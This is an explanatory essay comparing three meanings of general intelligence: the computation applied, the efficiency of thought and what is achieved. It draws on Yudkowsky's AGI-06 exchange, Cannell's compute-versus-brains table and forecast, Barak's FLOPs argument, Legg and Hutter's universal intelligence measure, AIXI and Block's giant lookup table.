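# General intelligence as computing resources and as efficiency of thought, in artificial and biological minds

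## Two meanings of general intelligence, and the terms needed to compare them

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of mental work. Psychologists apply the term to people, biologists to animals and computer scientists to machines, and all of them use it to compare minds. Calling one mind more intelligent than another can mean that it applies more computation to its tasks, or that it thinks better with a given amount of computation. People easily confuse both meanings with success, which is what a mind achieves however much computation it uses. The vocabulary of AI research doesn't help much here. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2026) observes that people often use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a loose label for various highly capable systems.

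### The exchange at AGI-06

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and human rationality, recounts in *Effortless Technique* that a researcher at AGI-06, a 2006 workshop on artificial general intelligence, suggested measuring an agent's intelligence by its processing cycles per second, bits of memory and sensory bandwidth (how fast its senses take in information). Yudkowsky replied with a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to count lines of code as a resource used, not as output. Surely, Yudkowsky said, an agent is less intelligent if it uses more memory, processing power and bandwidth "to accomplish the same task". When he retold the story in *Optimization* (2008), he proposed dividing what a mind achieves by the resources it uses.

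Some readers disagreed with him. One early commenter on *Effortless Technique* thought that the computing power a system uses can be a good measure of its intelligence in some circumstances, as with chess programs. Another held that two agents that accomplish the same task are equally intelligent, regardless of which resources each uses or how much. Years later, a third commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had missed the point. This commenter took the researcher to be describing one way intelligence can grow, the way proposed by the scaling hypothesis. That hypothesis holds that AI systems become more capable mainly through larger models, more data and more computation. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky had changed the question to one about efficiency by adding "to accomplish the same task".

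The late commenter is right about those five words. The researcher's proposal did not hold the task fixed. When the task and the result are both fixed, extra memory can only count against a machine, because the wording rules out the better result or harder task that the memory might have made possible. But Yudkowsky's reply also has merit, because a count of cycles and bits doesn't measure how well a machine uses them, and a warehouse of computers running a badly written program would score very high. The researcher may have meant the count as a predictor of ability, not a definition of it. Among chess programs of one design, more computation usually brings stronger play, so the count would track playing strength without being the same thing. Yudkowsky's short account doesn't make clear which the researcher meant.

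This report uses three terms for the positions in this argument. Resource-based intelligence is the total computation a mind applies to a task, which is roughly the researcher's idea. Efficiency-based intelligence is how well a mind thinks with a given amount of resources, which is Yudkowsky's idea. Achievement-based intelligence is how well a mind does across many tasks, whatever resources it uses. The commenter with the styrofoam peanuts held this view, as do the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

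### Resources, achievement and efficiency

A task is a piece of work with a starting situation and a standard for judging the result, such as winning a chess position or translating a contract. Generality is the number and variety of tasks that a mind can handle. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions from the European Union's AI Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition gives no number of tasks and no test of how different they must be.

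*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the examples of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at chess and Go but could solve no other problems. Researchers have no agreed way to weigh excellence at one task against passable performance at many. So a mind's achievement, meaning how well it does over a set of tasks, always depends on the choice of tasks and the weight given to each. The simplest score is the share of tasks that the mind solves.

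A resource is anything a mind uses to do a task, such as computation, memory, energy, time, data or money. A resource budget is the fixed amount of a resource that the mind may use. The most discussed resource for AI systems is compute, the amount of calculation performed, usually counted in FLOP. According to Our World in Data (2026), one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as addition or multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the format in which computers usually handle numbers with fractions). A petaFLOP is a quadrillion (10^15) FLOP. The AI Act's definition of a FLOP also includes assignments, the steps in which a program stores a value.

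FLOP measures a total amount of computation, though it is easily mistaken for a speed. The researcher at AGI-06 proposed cycles per second, which is a speed. A machine that performs one petaFLOP per second for 1,000 seconds applies 10^18 FLOP to its task. A machine a hundred times slower applies the same total if it runs for about 28 hours.

AI models also use compute at two different stages, the first of which is training. Training compute is the calculation used to build the model. In Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, it includes both pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, and fine-tuning, the later adjustment for particular uses. Papers often do not report training compute clearly, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for that research group's database of models, describes how its staff estimate it when necessary. One method starts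 from the number of hours the chips ran. For older models that calculated with whole numbers, the staff count those operations instead. These figures are useful, but they measure only how much calculation was done, not how much of it was useful.

Inference compute is the calculation spent each time someone uses the finished model. A comparison between models can depend on whether a person counts training compute or inference compute. Suppose one model took 1,000,000 units of compute to train and uses 1 unit per question, while a second took 1,000 units to train and uses 1,000 per question. The first model uses a thousandth as much compute per question. But its total compute, including training, is higher until both models have answered 1,000 questions, when each has used 1,001,000 units. After that, the second model's total is higher.

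Resources are what a mind uses, achievement is what it accomplishes with them, and efficiency is how well it turns resources into achievement. Let P(b) be the share of a set of tasks that a system solves on budget b. Then b is the resource, P(b) is the achievement, and plotting P(b) for every b gives the system's performance curve. Efficiency can be measured as the height of the curve at a given budget or as the smallest budget needed to reach a given height.

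### Systems A and B

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Two AI systems each attempt the same varied set of tasks twice, once with 10 units of compute and once with 1,000.

| Budget | Tasks solved by system A | Tasks solved by system B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 40% | 20% |
| 1,000 units | 50% | 80% |

If intelligence is the amount of computation applied, A and B are equally intelligent whenever they run on the same budget, even though one solves many more tasks than the other in both rows. By this definition, if A runs on 1,000 units and B on 10, A is a hundred times as intelligent as B. A is also a hundred times as intelligent on 1,000 units as it is on 10, although the share of tasks it solves rises by ten percentage points.

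If intelligence is what a system can achieve regardless of the resources it uses, B is more intelligent, with 80% against A's 50%. That comparison is of little use to somebody who has only 10 units, because B can't reach 80% with so few. If intelligence is how well a system thinks with given resources, A is more intelligent on 10 units and B on 1,000. Which system is more intelligent therefore depends on the meaning chosen and, under the efficiency-based meaning, on the amount of resources.

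Yudkowsky's wording does not escape this. He asked which agent needs less for the same result, and the answer depends on the result. Suppose, to have some numbers, that each system improves steadily with every tenfold increase in its budget, A by 5 percentage points and B by 30. Then

P_A(b) = 40 + 5 log₁₀(b/10) and P_B(b) = 20 + 30 log₁₀(b/10).

The curves cross at about 63 units, where both systems solve 44% of the tasks. To solve 40%, A needs 10 units and B about 46, so by Yudkowsky's test A is more intelligent. To solve 60%, B needs about 215 units and A would need 100,000, so by the same test B is. Real performance curves bend and flatten, so they are unlikely to follow these formulas, but the ranking reverses for any two curves that cross.

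Chen describes a crossing of this kind between two students. Student A learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90% of the material. Student B starts slowly but learns faster than A from that point on. Most subjects have no definite end at which to compare the students' total learning times, so Chen sees no way to decide which student is more intelligent if intelligence means learning efficiency, and counts this against the definition. It seems fairer to count it against any definition that reduces a whole learning curve to one number.

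### One word for several concepts

Rudolf Carnap, a leading twentieth-century philosopher of science, developed a method for dealing with vague concepts. The method, which he called explication, replaces a vague everyday concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). His example was "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them because the narrower concept was more useful in their work. Carnap asked whether such a replacement was satisfactory, since he thought it made no sense to ask whether it was correct. He gave four criteria: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness (how far it helps in stating laws and building theories) and, less importantly, simplicity.

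Before replacing a concept, one has to find out what people were using it for. Carnap did this for "probability" in 1950. Scholars had long attacked one another's definitions of it. Chen recounts that Carnap looked at what each of them had been trying to define and found that the many proposals described two concepts, so much of the quarrel had been between people talking about different things. One concept is degree of confirmation, or how strongly the evidence supports a statement. The other is relative frequency in the long run, as when a coin lands heads in half of a great many throws. Carnap held that the two are not interchangeable and that no broader concept covers both.

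The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, gives a second case of the problems a double meaning can cause. When scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, they can mean that the hypothesis is likely to be true given the evidence, with a probability above some threshold, or that the evidence has raised its probability. New evidence that lifts a hypothesis from 1% to 10% confirms it in the second sense, but the hypothesis is still probably false. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to mixing the two senses, since some of the assumptions were true of one and some of the other. He also admitted that he had confused the two senses in places in his own book.

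Chen applies Carnap's criteria to "intelligence" and hopes the word can have a single meaning. He grants that a science can manage with one word for two concepts, as computer scientists do with "complexity", which they use both for an algorithm's demands on time or space and for the number of layers in a neural network. But he wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing for a person as for a machine. So he examines six definitions (IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction) and then proposes a single definition of his own, the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction.

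That aim is reasonable, but Chen's definition doesn't answer the question about A and B. Accurate predictions and their benefits are achievements, and a system can have more of them because it computes more or because it computes better. The definition doesn't distinguish between these two causes. Using one word for both people and machines is a separate choice from using it for both inputs and outputs.

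The parallel with probability holds well in two respects. The AGI-06 dispute mostly disappears once each side states what it is measuring, and A and B show that the two meanings are not interchangeable, since they rank the same systems differently. The parallel is weaker on Carnap's further point, that no broader concept covers both meanings. Degrees of confirmation and frequencies are properties of different sorts of things, the first of statements and the second of repeatable kinds of event. Resources, achievement and efficiency are all properties of one system at work, and all three can be read from its performance curve if its budget is known. Probability had no such common ground, but the curve still does not provide the ranking that calling one system "more intelligent" requires.

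The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept with a more exact one is "to change the subject" rather than to solve the original problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear when stated precisely. Whether this reply succeeds depends on the case. Someone who asks whether a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a crow may have in mind something about their mental lives that no curve of tasks against budgets would capture. For A and B, the reply seems right. Once a reader has seen the table, being told which system is really more intelligent would add nothing to what they know about either one. They only need to decide which budget, and which of the three quantities, matters for their purpose. Carnap's method also allows several exact concepts to replace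 one vague one, each for its own purpose.

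## Intelligence as the amount of computation applied

Resource-based intelligence is the easiest of the three meanings to measure, because anyone with the right records can count operations without first deciding which tasks matter. Its weakness is the warehouse of computers running a bad program, which would outscore every living thing. So the people who defend it seldom claim that computation simply is intelligence. They claim that, among the minds that actually exist, the amount of computation is a good guide to ability. The argument runs roughly like this:

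1. Among systems that can learn, ability rises with compute.
2. Evolution and commercial competition remove wasteful designs, so the systems that survive turn compute into ability about equally well.
3. Compute therefore ranks minds roughly by ability.

Compute can rank minds by ability even if they aren't equally efficient. Suppose ability increases with effective compute, which is physical compute P multiplied by a factor E for how efficiently the mind uses it. Then mind 1 is abler than mind 2 when E₁P₁ > E₂P₂. If no mind is more than k times as efficient as any other, a mind with more than k times as much compute as another is always abler. With k = 100, a mind with a million times as much compute as another must be abler, but one with ten times as much may not be.

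### Cannell's formula and table

Jacob Cannell, the founder of a company that runs a market for computing power, set out a detailed version of the argument in 2022. He proposed that the performance of the best brains and artificial neural networks is roughly proportional to

P = C × T,

where C is the number of operations the system performs in each cycle and T is the number of cycles it spends learning. P is thus the system's lifetime training compute. Cannell attached two conditions. The architecture and the learning method must be flexible and efficient enough, and the system's memory capacity must be roughly in proportion to the data it learns from.

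He treated the time an animal takes to grow up as its training run. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses (connections between nerve cells), and he assumed that each can act 100 times a second. The bee matures in about ten days, or 10^6 seconds, so P = 10^9 × 100 × 10^6 = 10^17 operations. The human figure, 10^25, covers the first 30 years of life and depends on a disputed estimate of how many operations a brain performs per second. For artificial networks, he mostly used published estimates of training compute. The table gives some of his rows, with learning times from his notes on each animal.

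| System | P (operations) | Time spent learning | Cannell's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | about 1 day | roundworm |
| DQN (DeepMind's Atari player) | 4 × 10^15 | – | Atari games |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | about 10 days | general robot |
| Lizard | 10^19 | about 4 months | general robot |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | about 8 months | ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | about 3 years | tools, plans, self-recognition |
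| VPT (OpenAI's Minecraft player) | 5 × 10^22 | – | Minecraft |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) | 3 × 10^23 | – | multi-task language |
| Human | 10^25 | about 30 years | general intelligence |
| Ethereum mining | 5 × 10^28 | – | entropy |

Excluding the cryptocurrency Ethereum, Cannell had 17 cases: eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks. He said he chose them semi-randomly, guided by their rough importance, before he calculated anything. To rank the cases by intelligence, he asked readers to imagine a committee of experts. He thought the order of the six whole brains was obvious, and he placed the artificial systems by his own judgement, often by comparing a network with the part of a brain that does similar work.

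The formula rests on Cannell's theory that once a system has a universal learning architecture, one that can learn anything given enough compute and suitable data, new abilities appear automatically as it grows. He also thinks that a similar architecture evolved separately in many lineages. If so, people differ from ravens mainly in brain size and length of training.

P includes training compute but not inference compute, so it isn't quite what the researcher at AGI-06 meant. The two kinds of compute are harder to separate in an animal, because its brain keeps learning while it acts.

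### The forecast for 2026 to 2032

Cannell extended the growth trend of the largest AI training runs, allowing for slower improvement in chips, and estimated when it would reach the P of each animal. By this estimate, AI should have matched roundworms in the mid-1990s, honey bees between 2012 and 2016, and ravens between 2016 and 2024, and should match humans between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032.

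It is now late 2026, in the first year of that last window, and AI developers have reached the amount of compute he predicted. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects that a legal threshold of 10^25 would cover more of its models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of the models therefore probably took between one and ten human lifetimes of compute to train, by Cannell's count. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26.

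Whether AI has matched humans depends on the task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents, but says that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor without people. This neither confirms nor refutes Cannell's forecast, which has six more years to run. Still, someone who took the forecast seriously in 2022 would have been less surprised by the AI of 2026 than someone who expected such systems to be decades away.

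It is less clear how much credit the formula deserves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Developers use compute to train models to reason, so the finding doesn't show that compute stopped mattering. But these models also use more inference compute on each question. P has no term for that, so the formula may leave out part of the reason its forecast succeeded.

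### How much the hand-picked cases can support

Cannell said that P explains the ranking much better than any other simple candidate he knew of. The six whole brains can't establish this, because they fall in the same order by number of synapses alone, or by learning time alone, which runs from one day for the worm to 30 years for the human. When size, training time and compute all increase together, a matching order doesn't show which of them matters. The cases also span 14 powers of ten, from a worm to a person, and over that range almost anything that grows with the animal will give a plausible ranking.

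Machines are a better test because their compute and abilities need not rise together, and the two match less closely in machines. Cannell guessed that most people would place DQN near the honey bee or perhaps the lizard, but its P is 25 times lower than the bee's and 2,500 times lower than the lizard's. He placed VPT near the cat, though its P is 25 times the cat's.

Readers also disagreed with Cannell about how the machines rank. One thought that Gato, a DeepMind system trained on many different tasks, was less capable than a typical lizard, while Cannell would have put it closer to a raven. Those two animals differ by a factor of 2,000 in his own table, so an error of that size in the ranking would be hard to detect. The same reader said that PaLM, a Google language model with about a quarter of the human P, was far below human level. Cannell answered that PaLM should be compared with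 the language areas of the human brain, to which he assigned 10^24 operations. That comparison may be fairer, but a good fit is easier to find when he can choose between the whole brain and a part of it.

A more troubling correction concerns Cannell's claim that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans. After a reader objected, he looked into it further and withdrew the claim. He mentioned in passing that the claim also conflicted with his model, because VPT had far less training compute than a human. The claim was false, but once the formula is used to help judge a system's ability, that ability is no longer independent evidence for the formula.

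Cannell also chose systems that were successful or important. A large training run that produced a poor model was unlikely to be in the table, and such runs would weaken the link between compute and ability. He says he could add hundreds or thousands more successful systems and get essentially the same result. That may be true, but they would share the same bias. A fairer sample would take every training run above a certain size, including the failures.

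If "proportional" is read literally, the table implies that a human is 500 times as intelligent as a raven and 100 million times as intelligent as a bee. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each extra unit always means the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. The imagined committee provides only a ranking, which the logarithm or square root of P would fit as well as P does.

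### Barak's "local" unit

The computer scientist Boaz Barak defends a narrower claim in *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs*, an essay from before the release of GPT-5. He thinks the FLOP is the right unit for comparing the intelligence of models that share an architecture. As long as developers train transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) according to best practice, he argues, the more compute they use, the more intelligent the model. He doesn't propose FLOPs as a universal scale for people, elephants and GPT-4. He compares them to dollars, which measure wealth fairly well within one place and time but poorly across countries or centuries, because prices differ. For animals, his unit is the neuron, which he applies only among species of the same genus.

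"Local" thus means that the method stays fixed while the amount of compute varies. Barak's claim is much safer than Cannell's because it doesn't require evolution or markets to have equalised anything. He also writes that intelligence grows with the number of "load-bearing gradient steps". A gradient step is one small adjustment of the model's internal numbers during training. "Load-bearing" restricts the count to steps that do useful work, so Barak is no longer counting computation alone.

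The comparison with wealth is flawed because training compute measures what a developer has already used, whereas wealth measures what somebody can still buy. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ greatly in ability, just as two houses bought for a million dollars each may differ greatly in value.

Barak held that pretraining accounts for more than 99.9% of a model's training compute, and of its intelligence. He knew that small, well-tuned models could compete with models trained with perhaps a hundred times as much compute, but he attributed this to usefulness, which he distinguished from intelligence. The distinction makes sense for a clever model that won't follow instructions, but it is harder to defend for later models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of its models' perplexity after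 pretraining, a measure of how well they predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models.

Perplexity isn't compute, and changes in how OpenAI's models split up text may distort the record. But if nearly all of a model's intelligence came from pretraining, GPT-5.2 would be hardly more intelligent than GPT-4, and everything else it can do would count as usefulness. It seems better to drop the 99.9% figure and count later training too. The local claim still holds after that change, but only for models that developers train the same way in every phase.

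### Ethereum, the largest row in the table

Until September 2022, Ethereum relied on mining, in which computers raced to find a number that gave a small enough result when run through a hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input. Cryptographers design these functions so that a failed guess gives no hint about what to try next. Miners therefore guess at random.

Cannell estimated the network's total work from 2018 onwards. It performed about 3 × 10^14 hashes per second on average, roughly the output of three million high-end graphics cards. Hashing isn't floating-point arithmetic, so he counted the FLOP that the same cards could have performed. Multiplying 3 × 10^6 cards by 10^14 FLOP per second and 1.6 × 10^8 seconds gives about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the lifetime training compute of 5,000 people. The network learned nothing from this work, and Cannell entered zero in the columns for memory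 capacity and data.

The resource-based meaning fails as a definition of intelligence because it would make Ethereum the most intelligent thing in the table by a wide margin, and nobody believes that. Excluding Ethereum on the grounds that a mining network isn't a mind requires a criterion other than compute, and the obvious candidate is the ability to learn. Counting only the computation that goes into learning would also exclude Ethereum, where the amount is zero, but most cases are less clear. A well-designed training run produces much more learning than a badly designed one from the same amount of arithmetic. Discounting the wasted arithmetic gives a measure of effective compute, which already includes efficiency.

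The Ethereum row is less of a problem for Cannell's model as a rule for predicting ability, because he limited it to flexible and efficient learning systems, and a mining network is neither. A reader raised a similar objection to Barak, that adding compute to a hash map, a simple lookup table, will never produce intelligence. Barak's restriction to one architecture already excludes that case. The Ethereum row does rule out any version of the view without such a restriction.

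### Whether surviving minds are similarly efficient

This restriction, which Cannell states, makes his theory depend on efficiency. His headline formula, P = CT, leaves it out, so a reader who remembers only the formula will wrongly conclude that efficiency doesn't matter. His reasoning implies that evolution and markets select for efficiency because it matters a great deal, and that compute can rank the survivors only if this selection has made them similarly efficient.

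Some evidence favours this view. Animals have limited energy and companies have to buy chips, so both are under pressure to avoid waste. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that the core learning methods of language models have probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the adoption of a well-tuned transformer. A tenfold difference is small in a table that spans 14 powers of ten.

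But differences of that size can exist between models of about the same period. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to that essay, compares three families of language models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Gopher, from 2021, matched two families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute, and the reply found no obvious change of algorithm to explain this. Efficiency may also depend on size. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) notes that many improvements help little in small training runs and more in large ones. Larger systems would then gain from using compute better as well as from having more of it, and a plot of ability against P would show both gains as effects of more compute.

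The assumption is even weaker between brains and machines, and Cannell partly agrees. He told readers that there is a software gap between brains and current AI, and that a cat's brain makes better use of computation than VPT does. He also thinks that very large animals face less evolutionary pressure to keep their brains small, because a big brain uses only a small share of their energy. The long-finned pilot whale may have more synapses than a person. It matures sooner, but probably not by enough to bring its P below ours, so Cannell adds that a whale has less to learn in the open ocean. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on a factor outside P.

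An animal also starts life with some inherited structure in its brain. Scott Alexander's essay on Biological Anchors, a report that forecasts AI from comparisons with brains, multiplies 10^15 FLOP per second by the 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence to get 10^24 FLOP, only slightly more than the training compute of GPT-3. If human-level AI took so little compute, Alexander reasons, developers would have produced it by accident. He suggests that this much is enough for people because evolution has built useful assumptions into the structure of the brain. Cannell replies that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge and that evolution learns far more slowly than a brain does. But a small amount of inherited information could matter a great deal if it determines what a brain attends to and how it learns. P doesn't include this information, so any benefit from it would appear as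 higher efficiency.

### Cause, limit or correlate

Cannell makes three different claims about the link between compute and ability. His formula makes them proportional. He then says P is only a constraint on capability, though usually the dominant one. When readers press him, he says the model predicts only a correlation. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

The most defensible version of the claim is that compute limits intelligence. A system with little compute can't do much, but a system with a great deal may not do much either, so Ethereum is not a counterexample. Cannell anticipated this objection. He expected many models with more training compute than a human brain that most people would agree are not AGI, since general intelligence also needs a suitable architecture, training environment and objective. But we can rank minds by this limit only if they come close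 to reaching it, so Cannell also needs to claim that surviving systems are similarly efficient. Better learning methods also raise the limit by achieving more with the same compute.

Testing whether compute causes intelligence requires changing compute while keeping everything else fixed. Comparing ravens with cats doesn't do this, but AI developers have come fairly close. Michael Timothy Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls their strategy "scale-maxing", which means maximising resources such as compute, data and model size to make a system behave more intelligently. He compares it with "simp-maxing", which looks for the simplest model, and "w-maxing", which keeps the constraints on what a system does as weak as its purpose allows. Bennett calls the recent period of ever larger models "The Embiggening". One of his examples is GPT-3, with 175 billion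 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 45 terabytes of text.

Bennett accepts that scaling produced these advances, but he regards it as a way of building intelligence, which he defines as the ability to adapt, including how fast a system adapts and how much energy it needs to do so. He objects that the gains from scaling shrink as models grow, and that such models need too much energy and too many examples. He grants the argument that scale will eventually work, but says it rests entirely on the word "eventually." Slowing gains count against a simple proportion between compute and ability, at least on the scales that researchers use to measure performance, but they don't rule out compute as a cause.

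So compute increases ability in systems that can learn from it, but not in a mining network. It ranks minds more reliably when they differ greatly in how much compute they use. The gap between a roundworm and a person is 14 powers of ten, which no plausible difference in efficiency could cancel, but such differences may easily cancel the smaller gaps between leading AI models. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, and he says that compute has tracked progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders expected. If one developer gets three times as much from each operation as another, the second needs more than three times the compute to produce the better model.

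## Intelligence as what is achieved, whatever it costs

Ranking by achievement puts Ethereum's mining network near the bottom, because it can only guess numbers. Measuring intelligence this way therefore avoids the main problem with counting compute, but it requires a way to decide which tasks matter and how much. The best-known proposal is a formula that covers every task a computer could set.

### Universal intelligence

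Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten existing definitions of human intelligence. They argued that these share the idea of an individual pursuing some goal in surroundings it doesn't fully know in advance. They formalized this idea as an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar, so if the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one.

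Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
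- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

A row of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the formula, so a perfect result adds 1/1,024 to the score in a 10-bit environment and about a millionth in a 20-bit one.

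Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also fits these four numbers but continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer.

Specialists score low on this measure. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, picks the action that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner would lose every chess game to Deep Blue, yet it has more universal intelligence because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

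The formula still leaves some choice in how much each task counts, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter admit that a different machine can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing an agent on a large sample of environments.

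### AIXI, the agent with the top score

The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, an ideal agent with the highest universal intelligence of any possible agent. AIXI starts by treating every environment in E as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weight 2^(−K). As it makes observations, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them. Before each action, it works through every possible future, calculates the expected reward of each course of action across all the hypotheses, and chooses the best.

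Suppose the coins in the guessing game land heads nine times in ten. After enough rounds, AIXI would switch to guessing two heads, which is right 81% of the time, whereas guessing one head is right only 18% of the time. A person would do the same. But AIXI reaches this conclusion by considering every computable explanation of the coins, however complicated, which no real computer could do. Even if a computer were given the values of K, it would take far too long to calculate all possible futures.

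None of this work lowers AIXI's score. The environment receives only the agent's actions and waits for each one, so an agent that thinks for a century before every move scores as well as one that makes the same moves instantly. Universal intelligence does, however, depend on how much experience an agent needs. An agent that takes a thousand rounds to learn a game misses rewards that one that learns in fewer rounds collects, so the measure tests how "data efficient" an agent is, as Legg and Hutter point out.

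### Superfluous or wrong

Some definitions of intelligence do mention limited resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter object to all such definitions with a dilemma:

1. Limits on computation are either an unavoidable part of reality or they are not.
2. If they are unavoidable, every agent has them anyway, so mentioning them in the definition is superfluous.
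3. If they are avoidable, somebody may one day build an unbelievably powerful machine without them. It would be odd to deny that this machine was intelligent, so a definition that requires limits is wrong.

The dilemma works best against definitions that count an agent as intelligent only if its resources are scarce. It has less force against Yudkowsky's proposal, which compares how much different agents use. All cars need fuel, but comparing their consumption is useful because some need more than others. To exclude such comparisons, Legg and Hutter need another premise, and they state that people do not normally judge the intelligence of something relative to the resources it uses.

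Their example is a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. Its brain would be far smaller than ours, but they don't think we would call the rat more intelligent than a human for that reason. This seems to match how people talk. The rat's brain would astonish people and interest neuroscientists, but people would probably say that the rat was as clever as a human.

Legg and Hutter say that a key goal of artificial intelligence is to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. But they use "efficiency" to mean how little computation a system needs to achieve its intelligence, so efficiency can't be part of what intelligence is. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel later proposed a variant of their measure that adjusts for resources.

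A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays made the same point by comparing a supercomputer that thinks at the level of a third-grade pupil with a phone that thinks at second-grade level and uses a thousandth of the resources. The reader expected people to call the supercomputer more intelligent despite its inefficiency, because "intelligence" in ordinary English refers to power.

That example counts against measuring intelligence by efficiency, but it can't show whether to measure it by achievement or by compute, because the supercomputer has more of both. Swapping the grade levels separates the two measures. If the phone thinks at third-grade level and the supercomputer at second-grade level, the supercomputer still has a thousand times the compute, but the phone achieves more. Few people would then call the supercomputer more intelligent.

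### The giant lookup table

The hardest case for defining intelligence by achievement is a machine that behaves perfectly but hardly thinks. Such a machine could have a table that lists everything a person could type in an hour-long conversation, with a sensible reply stored for each point. It would only look up the conversation so far and print the stored reply, yet it would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a human by exchanging typed messages.

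In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used such a machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in whether they are intelligent. His argument assumes that the table could behave as well as an intelligent being and that it would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reject the second assumption. "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient," they write. They would count a table that could solve a huge range of problems as intelligent because it would have an amazing ability.

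Other critics reply that the table could not exist because it would be too large. Legg and Hutter mention an estimate that English contains about one bit of information per character, given everything a human reader knows. By that estimate, the number of plausible messages doubles with each character. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 particles, or about 2^266, so a table with one entry per particle would run out after the judge had typed about 266 characters. A table for video would be much larger, since a single black-and-white picture with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey has 256^1,000,000 possible versions.

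The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made this reply rigorous in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) by calculating how much information space and time can hold and transmit. His blog summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), concludes from the laws of physics alone that a memorising machine could pass a test lasting a few seconds at most.

This is a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence about real machines, since anything that converses well for an hour must use far less storage than a table of whole conversations would. But the reply does not show that the table would be intelligent if it existed, and Block was asking what intelligence is. Admirers of AIXI also cannot easily dismiss the table as physically impossible, since AIXI is impossible too. And because the table is impossible only for needing too much storage, a critic who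 uses this reply admits that intelligent behaviour in our universe requires a fairly efficient mind.

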